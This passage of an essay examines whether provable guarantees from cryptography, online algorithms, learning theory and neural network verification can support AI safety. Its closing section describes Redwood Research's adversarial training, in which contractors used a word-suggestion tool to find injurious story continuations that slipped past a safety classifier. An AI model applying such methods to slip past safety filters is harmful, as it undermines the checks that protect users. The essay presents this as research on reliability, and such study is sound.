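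For Regev's reduction the gap is much larger. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, put realistic values into his theorem and got a gap of $2^{504}$. To guarantee that an attack takes $2^{128}$ operations, one would need a lattice problem that takes $2^{632}$ operations to solve. Koblitz and Menezes also found that nobody has seriously studied how hard the lattice problem is at the level of approximation that the theorem uses. They give an even more extreme example, in which an asymptotic analysis of a random-number generator, valid for sufficiently large keys, seemed to allow nine secure bits per step with a 768-bit key. When they put that key size into the best concrete bounds, one bound was vacuous because it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was a huge negative number.

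Chris Peikert, a leading lattice cryptographer, defends worst-case reductions as a "hard-and-fast guarantee" that prevents the unexpected weaknesses found in schemes without them. Koblitz and Menezes call this misleading, since practical readers will expect a concrete level of security. They are right that the reduction doesn't supply one, and NIST's lattice standards instead base key sizes on how much computation the best known attacks require. But Peikert has a point about the design, because the reduction is good evidence that random LWE problems have no special weakness that the hardest lattice problems lack.

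A loose reduction sometimes reflects a real weakness. The security proof for the signature scheme MQDSS held only for sufficiently large keys, so its designers chose key sizes based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem and claimed that forging a signature would take $2^{128}$ operations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge one in $2^{95}$ operations, about 8.6 billion times fewer.

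Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to keep writing proofs. Proofs force designers to be precise and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. When a designer gets stuck on a proof, the obstacle may point to an attack, and changing the scheme can remove both. However, changes made only to complete a proof can complicate a scheme and create new weaknesses.

Some of the most trusted cryptography has no reduction to a well-known hard problem. AES, the cipher that encrypts most web traffic, is one example. Confidence in it comes from 25 years of failed attacks. An exact definition of security is still useful, because it determines what counts as a successful attack.

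### When the assumption fails

SIKE was a candidate in the same NIST competition that produced the lattice standards. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret path between two elliptic curves. The underlying protocol dated from 2011, and the best known general attacks took exponential time (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). SIKE advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

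Less than a month later, an attack made SIKE useless. Castryck and Decru reported in a preliminary version of their paper that their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. The program also took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

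The reduction for SIKE was still valid, but the problem on which it based SIKE's security had turned out to be easy. The two parties in the protocol publish their curves and what their secret paths do to certain points, and the attack uses this information about the points. Finding a path between two curves without it is still believed to be hard. SIKE's designers had therefore assumed that a more specialized problem was hard, which is the kind of assumption Koblitz and Menezes warn about. They list several others that failed, including four false variants of an assumption that cryptographers introduced from 2013 onwards for new tools called multilinear maps.

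The break also supports Peikert, because SIKE had no reduction from the hardest cases of the general problem. But no reduction would help if somebody found a fast algorithm for all lattices. To guard against that possibility, Akamai combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both.

### Paging

Paging is the standard example of an online problem. A computer keeps some pages of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, which is called a fault, the computer has to fetch the page and remove another to make room. The least-recently-used rule (LRU) removes the page that has gone longest without a request.

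Any rule can be made to fault on every request if the program keeps asking for new pages, so the number of faults alone is uninformative. Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, instead compared each rule with the best possible decisions in hindsight. An algorithm $A$ is $\rho$-competitive if there is a constant $b$ such that, for every sequence of requests $\sigma$,

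$$\text{cost}_A(\sigma)\le\rho\cdot\text{cost}_{\text{OPT}}(\sigma)+b,$$

where OPT knows the whole sequence in advance. For paging, OPT removes the page whose next request is furthest in the future.

With a cache of 100 pages, LRU is 100-competitive, and some request sequences reach that ratio. If a program cycles through 101 pages in order, LRU always removes the page that the program will request next, so it faults on every request, while OPT faults once in every hundred. No deterministic online rule has a better ratio, because an adversary can always request whichever of the 101 pages is missing from the cache.

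LRU does much better against an optimal rule with a smaller cache. Suppose LRU has a cache of 100 pages and the optimal rule has a cache of 50. We can divide the sequence into phases in which LRU faults 100 times. Each phase includes requests for at least 100 different pages, not counting the last page requested before the phase began. The optimal rule starts the phase holding that last page and at most 49 others, so it faults at least $100-49=51$ times. LRU therefore faults at most $100/51\approx1.96$ times as often. Doubling the cache thus makes up for not knowing future requests, to within a factor of about two.

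In experiments, LRU usually faults only a small constant factor more often than OPT with the same cache, and this factor does not grow with cache size. The worst-case ratio of 100 is therefore a poor prediction of LRU's performance. It is also a poor guide to choosing a rule. The flush-when-full rule, which empties the whole cache whenever it runs out of room, has the same ratio as LRU but does much worse in practice. The ratio does identify one very bad rule, which removes the page that arrived most recently. If a program alternates between two pages that are not in the full cache, this rule faults on every request, while OPT soon has both pages.

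Real programs tend to request the same few pages repeatedly. Theorists had to know what real requests look like to add a measure of this tendency to their model. With that measure included, LRU outperformed its rivals in the model, and the predicted fault rates were close to the observed ones.

### From regret to training neural networks

Regret bounds have predicted performance better than competitive ratios have. In the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, a learner gives each of $N$ experts a starting weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and every expert has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner then multiplies expert $i$'s weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the expert's loss in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate.

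The proof follows the total weight, which starts at $N$. It can't fall below the best expert's own weight, $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$, where $L_{\text{best}}$ is that expert's total loss. But whenever the learner expects to lose a lot, the total weight falls a lot, because experts with large losses must have held much of it. In each round, its logarithm changes by at most $-\eta$ times the learner's expected loss, plus $\eta^2/8$. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

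$$\text{Regret}_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The bound is smallest when $\eta$ makes the two terms equal, which gives $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 107, roughly a third of Hartline's bound.

A simple example shows that no algorithm could do much better. Suppose a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's loss to 0 or 1 in each round. Any learner then expects to lose 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, while the luckiest of the ten experts loses about 4,923 on average. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 77, not far below the guarantee of 107. Freund and Schapire also adapted Hedge's reweighting to create AdaBoost, a widely used algorithm that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

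Training a neural network can also be treated as an online problem, in which the learner chooses the weights in each round and then suffers a loss on the next batch of examples. In 2011 Duchi, Hazan and Singer used this approach to design AdaGrad. In ordinary gradient descent, every weight has the same step size. AdaGrad gives each weight its own:

$$x_{t+1,i}=x_{t,i}-\frac{\eta\,g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t}g_{s,i}^2}},$$

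where $g_{t,i}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$ in round $t$. Weights that rarely matter therefore take larger steps when they do. Duchi and colleagues derived this rule by asking which step sizes would have made their regret bound smallest in hindsight. The bound holds for any sequence of convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped ones without separate valleys.

AdaGrad's sum of squared slopes can only grow, so its steps become very small in long training runs. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, instead uses an average that gives older squared slopes less and less weight. It also smooths the slopes themselves. Kingma and Ba published a proof that Adam's regret on convex losses grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Adam, with small changes, became the standard way to train large neural networks.

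In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar found that the proof was wrong. It relied on the effective step size never growing, which AdaGrad's sum ensures but Adam's fading average doesn't. In one of their counterexamples, the algorithm chooses a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the losses repeat in a cycle of three, for example $3x$, $-x$ and $-x$. Each cycle adds up to $x$, so the best choice is $-1$. With a quickly fading average and no smoothing, Adam divides the large slope by roughly its own size. In units of the step size, it moves about 1.05 to the left, then 0.76 and 0.97 to the right. So it ends up at $+1$, the worst possible choice, and adds 2 to its regret in every cycle.

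Reddi and colleagues proved that such an example exists for any fixed settings of Adam in the usual range. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that, for a given problem of a certain type, unmodified Adam gets at least close to a point where the loss is flat, as long as its running average decays slowly enough. The counterexample is correct, but it assumes an adversary who chooses the problem after the settings are fixed, whereas people who train networks choose the settings after they know the problem.

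Neural network losses are not convex, so even a correct version of the original theorem would not have covered them. Judged by the four questions, AdaGrad and Adam do badly on assumptions and very well on practical influence. Worst-case theory led to a good algorithm, but the theorem mostly doesn't explain why it works on neural networks. Regret bounds are also central to Kosoy's work on alignment, where more depends on the assumptions.

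### Correcting the worst case

The simplex method is the best-known case of an algorithm that works far better than its worst case suggests. It solves linear programs, such as finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The possible solutions form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution at each step. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems with $n$ variables on which a standard version visits all $2^n$ corners. With 50 variables and a million steps per second, that would take about 36 years. On practical problems, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. The ellipsoid method, which appeared in 1979, has a much better worst-case guarantee but is far slower in practice.

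In 2001 Spielman and Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis. The adversary picks the problem, and then small random noise changes its numbers. The measure is the worst expected running time after the noise,

$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,T(x+\sigma g)\,\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $g$ is a random vector. Spielman and Teng proved that, by this measure, the simplex method's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$. Klee and Minty's examples depend on a precise arrangement of numbers, and noise destroys it.

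This explained why the method is fast, but the original bound was useless as a prediction. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, it grows in proportion to $d^{55}n^{86}\sigma^{-30}$. Even with $\sigma=1$, a problem with 10 variables and 100 constraints gives about $10^{227}$, although it has fewer than $2\times10^{13}$ corners to visit. Theorists have since improved the bound many times. Bach and Huiberts's 2025 version gives about 80,000 steps for this example with $\sigma=0.01$, ignoring constant factors.

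Smoothed analysis and the work on paging with realistic requests are both part of what Roughgarden calls "beyond worst-case" analysis. Researchers keep some of the adversary's power but add a fact about real inputs. For the simplex method, they add that measurements and prices are never exact. It is less clear what to add for AI systems. Noise would be a poor choice if the inputs come from a hostile user, who controls every character of a prompt.

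The original worst-case approach also helped linear programming in practice. The search for faster algorithms with worst-case guarantees led to Karmarkar's interior-point method in 1984, and its descendants now compete with the simplex method in commercial software.

### Choosing what to prove things about

Participants on an AI safety forum debated whether cryptography's record is relevant to AI. One argued that people who defend computer systems improve security step by step rather than looking for airtight guarantees. Even RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the unproved belief that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. A reader replied that cryptographers had nevertheless produced many innovations by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The first participant agreed, but said that encryption is a small part of security, since a proof about an algorithm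 does not prevent private keys from leaking, and that theory has less to offer in deep learning than in cryptography. The reader accepted both points but still thought the comparison useful, because ARC's style of reasoning resembled a cryptographer's.

Theory has less to offer alignment mainly because cryptographers choose the object they prove things about. Regev could pick equations whose errors made the reduction work. If he had got stuck, he could have changed the scheme, because any secure scheme would do. Hedge and AdaGrad are also simple rules that people wrote down partly because they could prove something about them. When the description in the proof differed from the real object, as with Bluetooth, the guarantee failed.

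With a trained network, by contrast, developers choose the architecture and the training algorithm, but gradient descent finds the weights, selecting them for low loss rather than ease of analysis. If a proof about the finished network fails, developers can't simply swap one part for another that is easier to analyse, because nobody knows what most of the parts do. They can retrain the network, perhaps with a restricted design, but then they have to show that the new network is still good enough to use. Theorists have more freedom with what people still design, such as the training algorithm, the oversight procedure and the surrounding software.

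## Do provable bounds say anything useful about trained neural networks?

Theorists can compute bounds for a trained network even though its weights come from gradient descent. Some of these bounds put an upper limit on the network's average error on new data. Others certify that it gives the right answer on every input in some small region. Researchers have computed both kinds for real networks, so we can judge the bounds by their actual values.

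### Why the classical bounds fail

A network's error on new data is its error on the training data plus the generalisation gap. Developers can measure the training error, so theorists try to bound the gap.

The simplest bound starts with a single rule that somebody fixed before seeing any data. On $m$ independent examples, the chance that the rule's measured error understates its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. But training chooses a rule after seeing the data, and it may choose one that was merely lucky on those examples. The bound therefore has to allow for every rule that training could have chosen. With $k$ possible rules, the chance that any of them is that lucky is at most $k\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives

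$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a thousand rules, 50,000 examples and a $\delta$ of 1%, the gap is at most about one percentage point.

A neural network can represent far more than a thousand rules. Classical theory replaces $\ln k$ with a measure of capacity, such as the size of the largest set of inputs that the network could label in every possible way. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{\text{capacity}/m}$. For a network with a capacity of about one million and 50,000 training examples, the bound is about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

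In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that calculating capacity more carefully would not make the bounds useful. They trained ordinary networks on a standard set of images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error is the same in both cases, so it must be loose enough to hold for a network that does no better than chance.

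Theorists then hoped to get useful bounds by considering only the networks that gradient descent finds. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found a case in which even this fails. They trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, and the networks did very well on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each of a network's training points to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got these points wrong, although together they look exactly like an ordinary random sample. Classical bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that a single limit on the gap between training error and error on new points holds for every network in a set. For almost any sample, the set here includes a network that gets the whole sample wrong. The limit therefore has to be close to 100%, even though every network in the set is accurate on average.

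### Paying for complexity

The bounds that do work make a larger allowance for complicated networks than for simple ones. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each possible network $h$ a share $P(h)$ of the failure probability, with the shares adding up to at most 1. The same argument as before then gives

$$\text{gap}(h)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Equal shares of $1/k$ give back the earlier formula. Giving a network that compresses to $C$ bits a share of roughly $2^{-C}$ is more useful, because networks with short descriptions then get tight bounds, however many weights they have. But the descriptions must be very short. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most ten percentage points only if the network compresses to about 1,400 bits or fewer.

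In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first informative bounds for deep networks with more weights than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes theory, in which the weights are random and the bound depends on how far their distribution has moved from one fixed in advance. Starting from a trained network, they looked for the most noise they could add to the weights without spoiling its performance on the training data. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise can be described with few digits. On a simplified task with handwritten digits, their best bound on the error rate was loose, at about 16% for a randomised network whose measured error was about 3%.

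### Bounds for language models

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the actual next token using the model's predictions. A loss of $b$ bits means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $2^b$ equally likely tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

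In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first informative bounds for such models. The loss has no upper limit, because a model may give the correct token a probability close to zero, so they mixed a little random guessing into every prediction to cap the loss. They counted each document as one example because tokens in the same document depend on each other. This left relatively few examples, and they had to compress the model severely by training it with only a small number of adjustable values.

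For a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits, and the model's first choice of token was guaranteed to be wrong at most 96.4% of the time. The bound for the ordinary version was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. But the compressed model predicted text too poorly to be useful. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary version, which is equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens instead of about 20. It often produced ungrammatical text.

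Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed much of this problem by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens are not independent, but each one is a random draw given the text before it. The difference between the model's loss on that token and its expected loss there therefore averages zero, whatever came earlier. Sums of these differences, called martingales, stay close to zero almost as reliably as sums of independent terms. One of the datasets has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the bound allows far larger descriptions of the model. The researchers could use existing models and round their weights, to as few as 2 bits each for Meta's LLaMA2 models.

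| Model | Weights | What counts as an example | Bound on loss (bits) | Random guessing (bits) | Bound on first-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heavily compressed | 124 million | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, rounded | 124 million | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large, rounded | 774 million | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded | 7 billion | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
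| LLaMA2-13B, rounded | 13 billion | Token | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded | 70 billion | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

These bounds are informative, but they rank the LLaMA2 models in the wrong order. The 70-billion-weight model predicts text better than the smaller ones but has the worst bound. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes about 140 billion bits, and the square root in the formula comes to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the 7-billion-weight model. The formula multiplies the square root by the range of possible losses, which is at least 15 bits unless random guessing makes up more than half of each prediction. The penalty is therefore at least 3 bits for the larger model and about 1 for the smaller one, and this difference outweighs the larger model's better predictions.

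Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound that improves with size. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Their proof takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. If it varies little, luck matters less, and the main penalty is proportional to the complexity

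$$\mathcal{C}\approx\frac{\text{weights}\times\text{bits per weight}\times\ln 2}{\text{tokens}}$$

instead of its square root. In an example with 3 bits per weight, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9. The penalties add up to about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2, while random guessing would cost about 11.

The researchers tested the bound on the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding its weights to 4 bits damaged it too much. Across the others, the bound fell as models grew because the loss varied less and rounding did less damage, but the two largest penalties stayed the same. Finzi and colleagues also estimated complexity from the training curve instead of the number of weights. By that measure, the information in a model grows only roughly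 as the square root of its size. The resulting bounds are worse for the Pythia models but should become better than the bounds based on the number of weights at 20 to 30 billion weights.

Newer work has not always produced tighter bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting a model's internal features instead of its weights. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, barely better than guessing, and becomes vacuous with a smaller calibration set. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. Other papers address different stages of development. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds for prompts optimised by an algorithm, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program can check the answers.

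### What a bound on average loss leaves out

A developer who only wants to know how well a model performs can get a better guarantee from a test set. The model is fixed before testing, so the formula for a single rule applies. With 10,000 independent test examples, the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. This guarantee holds for a model of any size, without compression. By contrast, Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the real generalisation gap is usually extremely small for models trained for about one pass over their data, so most of the 1.8 nats in their example is slack in the bound.

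These bounds are valuable because they explain why large networks generalise at all. They are evidence that language models find regularities in text instead of memorising it, since a model that only memorised could not have a short description. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence before training, the bound got worse, and the bound on first-choice error became vacuous. They also computed the same kind of bound for simple statistics of neighbouring words. These did no better than 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2, so the network's bound must reflect more than common word pairs.

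For safety, the most serious omission from these bounds is distribution shift. The document-level bounds assume that new documents come from the same source as the training documents. The token-level bounds are narrower still, covering only contexts that already occur in the dataset, with the next token drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues say explicitly that these bounds do not cover different contexts, and a user's prompt is nearly always a different context. They reply that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, and that the quantity they bound closely tracks how well GPT-2 models do on other tasks. This is a reason to think the quantity is meaningful, but the correlation was observed in only a few models and is not part of the theorem.

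The bounds also concern how well a model predicts ordinary web text, which is far from anything that matters for alignment. LLaMA2's chat versions have worse bounds than the originals because training a model for dialogue makes it worse at predicting that text. The bounds share the weakness of the malware filter's guarantee, since they are on an average, which rare failures barely affect. They are exactly specified and, since 2024, have been informative for models that people have used, but their assumptions fail in deployment.

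There is also little sign that these bounds have changed how anyone trains a model. Finzi and colleagues aimed for understanding rather than new algorithms. In 2026, a theorist started the blog Under the Assumptions to examine the usefulness of deep learning theory. Its first post, *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, lists whether theory has contributed anything to practice among the questions the theorist cannot yet answer.

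### Certificates for one network

Formal verification avoids the problem of distribution shift by proving a property of every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the set usually contains all images that differ from a given photograph by at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. The guarantee holds regardless of where those images come from or how the developer trained the network.

Most verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Take a network whose input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. One neuron computes $\max(0,x)$, another computes $\max(0,-x)$, and the output is their sum. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows that the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. If safety requires an output below 1.5, the first attempt at a proof fails, as in Christiano's example of $x-x$. The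 verifier then splits the problem into two cases. When $x \ge 0$ the second neuron is 0, and when $x \le 0$ the first is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. However, each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently).

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year up to 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding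 a counterexample in 1,182. The second-place tool, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108.

The success rate depends on which problems people submit, and many of the networks are small. The networks in the oldest benchmark, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 13,000 weights each. The standard image classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which are the most similar to language models, have about 70,000 weights, roughly a million times fewer than LLaMA2-70B. Their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the verifier only has to prove that brightness changes of one step out of 255 don't alter the classification.

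Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks trained in this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. For changes of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel, one network classifies 83.5% of photographs correctly, and the verifier certifies 66.0%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network for the 2-step case classifies 85.4% correctly, but the verifier certifies only 60.3%, partly because it ran out of time on 14% of the photographs, about twice as many as for the narrower network. It had 1,000 seconds for each photograph.

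Robustness to small pixel changes can be specified exactly, but it is only a stand-in for what people care about. Two of the competition's benchmarks are meant to come closer to that. In one, a second network slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts before passing it to a classifier, and the certificate covers a range of slants. This is a guarantee against distribution shift if the second network's slanted digits look like real ones.

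The other benchmark concerns language, and one of its tasks is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns a sentence and several rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those points. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into points. The proof, though correct, therefore does not establish that the chatbot will recognise the question however the user phrases it.

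A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One respected verifier had 94 such failures, and the winner had one. Many verifiers also analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round every result, and the rounding can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that an independent program can check.

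Verification still does better on the second question than anything else in this section, because it needs almost no assumptions about the trained network. It has also drawn some interest from industry. The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark for predicting how long aircraft parts will last, since regulators require strong evidence before they approve such software. The main weakness is scale. A proof that works for 70,000 weights proves nothing about a language model, and even a verifier that could handle a language model would need a better specification than a box.

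### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it doesn't use their weights. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies of it with random noise added, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to models that process both images and text, gives the basic reason it works. A small change to an image can change $f$'s answer completely, but it can hardly change the distribution of noisy copies, so it can hardly change how often $f$ gives each answer on those copies.

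Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how small the change must be in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $f$ gives the most common answer on a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies. The adversary may move the image a distance $r$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the worst case, $f$ gives that answer on one side of a flat boundary, and the adversary moves straight towards it. The fraction then falls to

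$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The vote stays the same as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is 1.16. Since $p$ is unknown and must be estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ could be slightly below 1, so the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 1.9.

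On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This radius allows an adversary to change one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all 150,528 values in the image by a third of one brightness step each. The certificate is therefore informative for a network of realistic size, but it covers only changes that are too small to see or confined to very few pixels.

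Larger radii are harder to certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier methods on the small photographs in ten classes, with distance measured as the sum of the pixel changes. The best of them, from 2020, certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3 when the network was trained on noisy images. With ordinary training, the same method certified about 10%, no better than guessing.

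The method is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time, or nearly two minutes per image. Many researchers therefore certify only a sample. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 500 ImageNet images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. To speed up certification, *RRISE* trains another network to predict the result of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

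Smoothing needs no assumptions about how training went or what the network learned, and it has produced certificates for networks far too large for most verifiers. But an attacker can change an input by more than the certified radius. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle states that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes these certificates as guarantees against additive perturbations. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign usually changes the image by much more than the certificate covers. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, so a developer has to run the network many times on every input.

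### Turning explanations into proofs

Verification treats every weight as potentially important. If researchers understood what algorithm a network's weights carry out, which is the goal of mechanistic interpretability, they might be able to write a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

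Gross and colleagues used very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. The transformers had one layer and none of the MLP blocks that hold most of a language model's weights. The accuracy of such a network can be proved without understanding how it works, by running it on every possible list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that means about 17 million runs. This proof gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the list makes it 64 times longer.

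An explanation of how the network works lets the proof skip most of these cases. In these networks, an attention mechanism puts more weight on larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number that receives the most attention. A proof can check each of these steps separately, without trying all the combinations. But the explanation is only approximately true, because the real weights deviate from this simple pattern in many small ways. A short proof does not calculate the combined effect of these deviations, so it has to assume the most harmful one.

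The main obstacle to proving tight bounds turned out to be what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. These are small errors that an explanation of the network doesn't account for, and they add up in a worst-case bound. Suppose there are 100 of them, each of which shifts a result by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is about 0.1. In the worst case they all point the same way and the total is 1, ten times as large. With 10,000 errors, the worst case is a hundred times larger than the typical one. Gross and colleagues compared about a hundred proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but that the bounds weakened less when the proof used a more faithful explanation of the network.

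The experiment is useful as a test of explanations, because an explanation that leaves out something important gives a poor bound. It has made little progress as a source of guarantees. The task has an exact specification and the proofs assume nothing false about the network, but the bounds concern toy models, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Larger networks have more layers, and a worst-case allowance made in one layer carries into the next, so the bounds should get looser with scale. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds and estimating the typical effect of the parts left unexplained, which is close to what ARC now attempts.

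### Searching for failures instead of proving their absence

All these guarantees require a property that can be stated exactly. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried to get very high reliability without such a property, using the first of Christiano's three approaches.

The researchers started with a language model that continued short pieces of fan fiction, and added a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Injury stood in for catastrophe. People can usually recognise it easily, but it is hard to define formally. Some odd cases still require a judgement call. In one passage, a boy has already cut himself, and the continuation says that it didn't hurt. The researchers counted this as safe, but all four of their classifiers rejected it.

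Contractors then looked for injurious continuations that the classifier would accept. Some wrote them by hand, and others used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained the classifier on the failures and repeated the process.

On ordinary stories, the original classifier with a strict threshold reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% without making the stories noticeably worse. Adversarial training did not improve on that figure, which was near the limit of what the researchers could measure, but it did make deliberate attacks harder. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

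Redwood first presented these results as encouraging, but within months its researchers wrote that the tone had been too positive. They had hoped to build a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and they had fallen well short. Random sampling still produced failures, and some that attackers found were blatant. They thought that an easier task and more rounds of attack and training might have worked better.

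That reassessment seems right. A failure rate of 0.003% still means about 30 failures in a million stories, and a determined attacker needs less than an hour to find another. In Christiano's imagined case, where each further failure takes twice as long to find as the last, the whole project gained about one such doubling. The numbers also depend on these contractors and this tool, so they don't bound what a better attacker could do.

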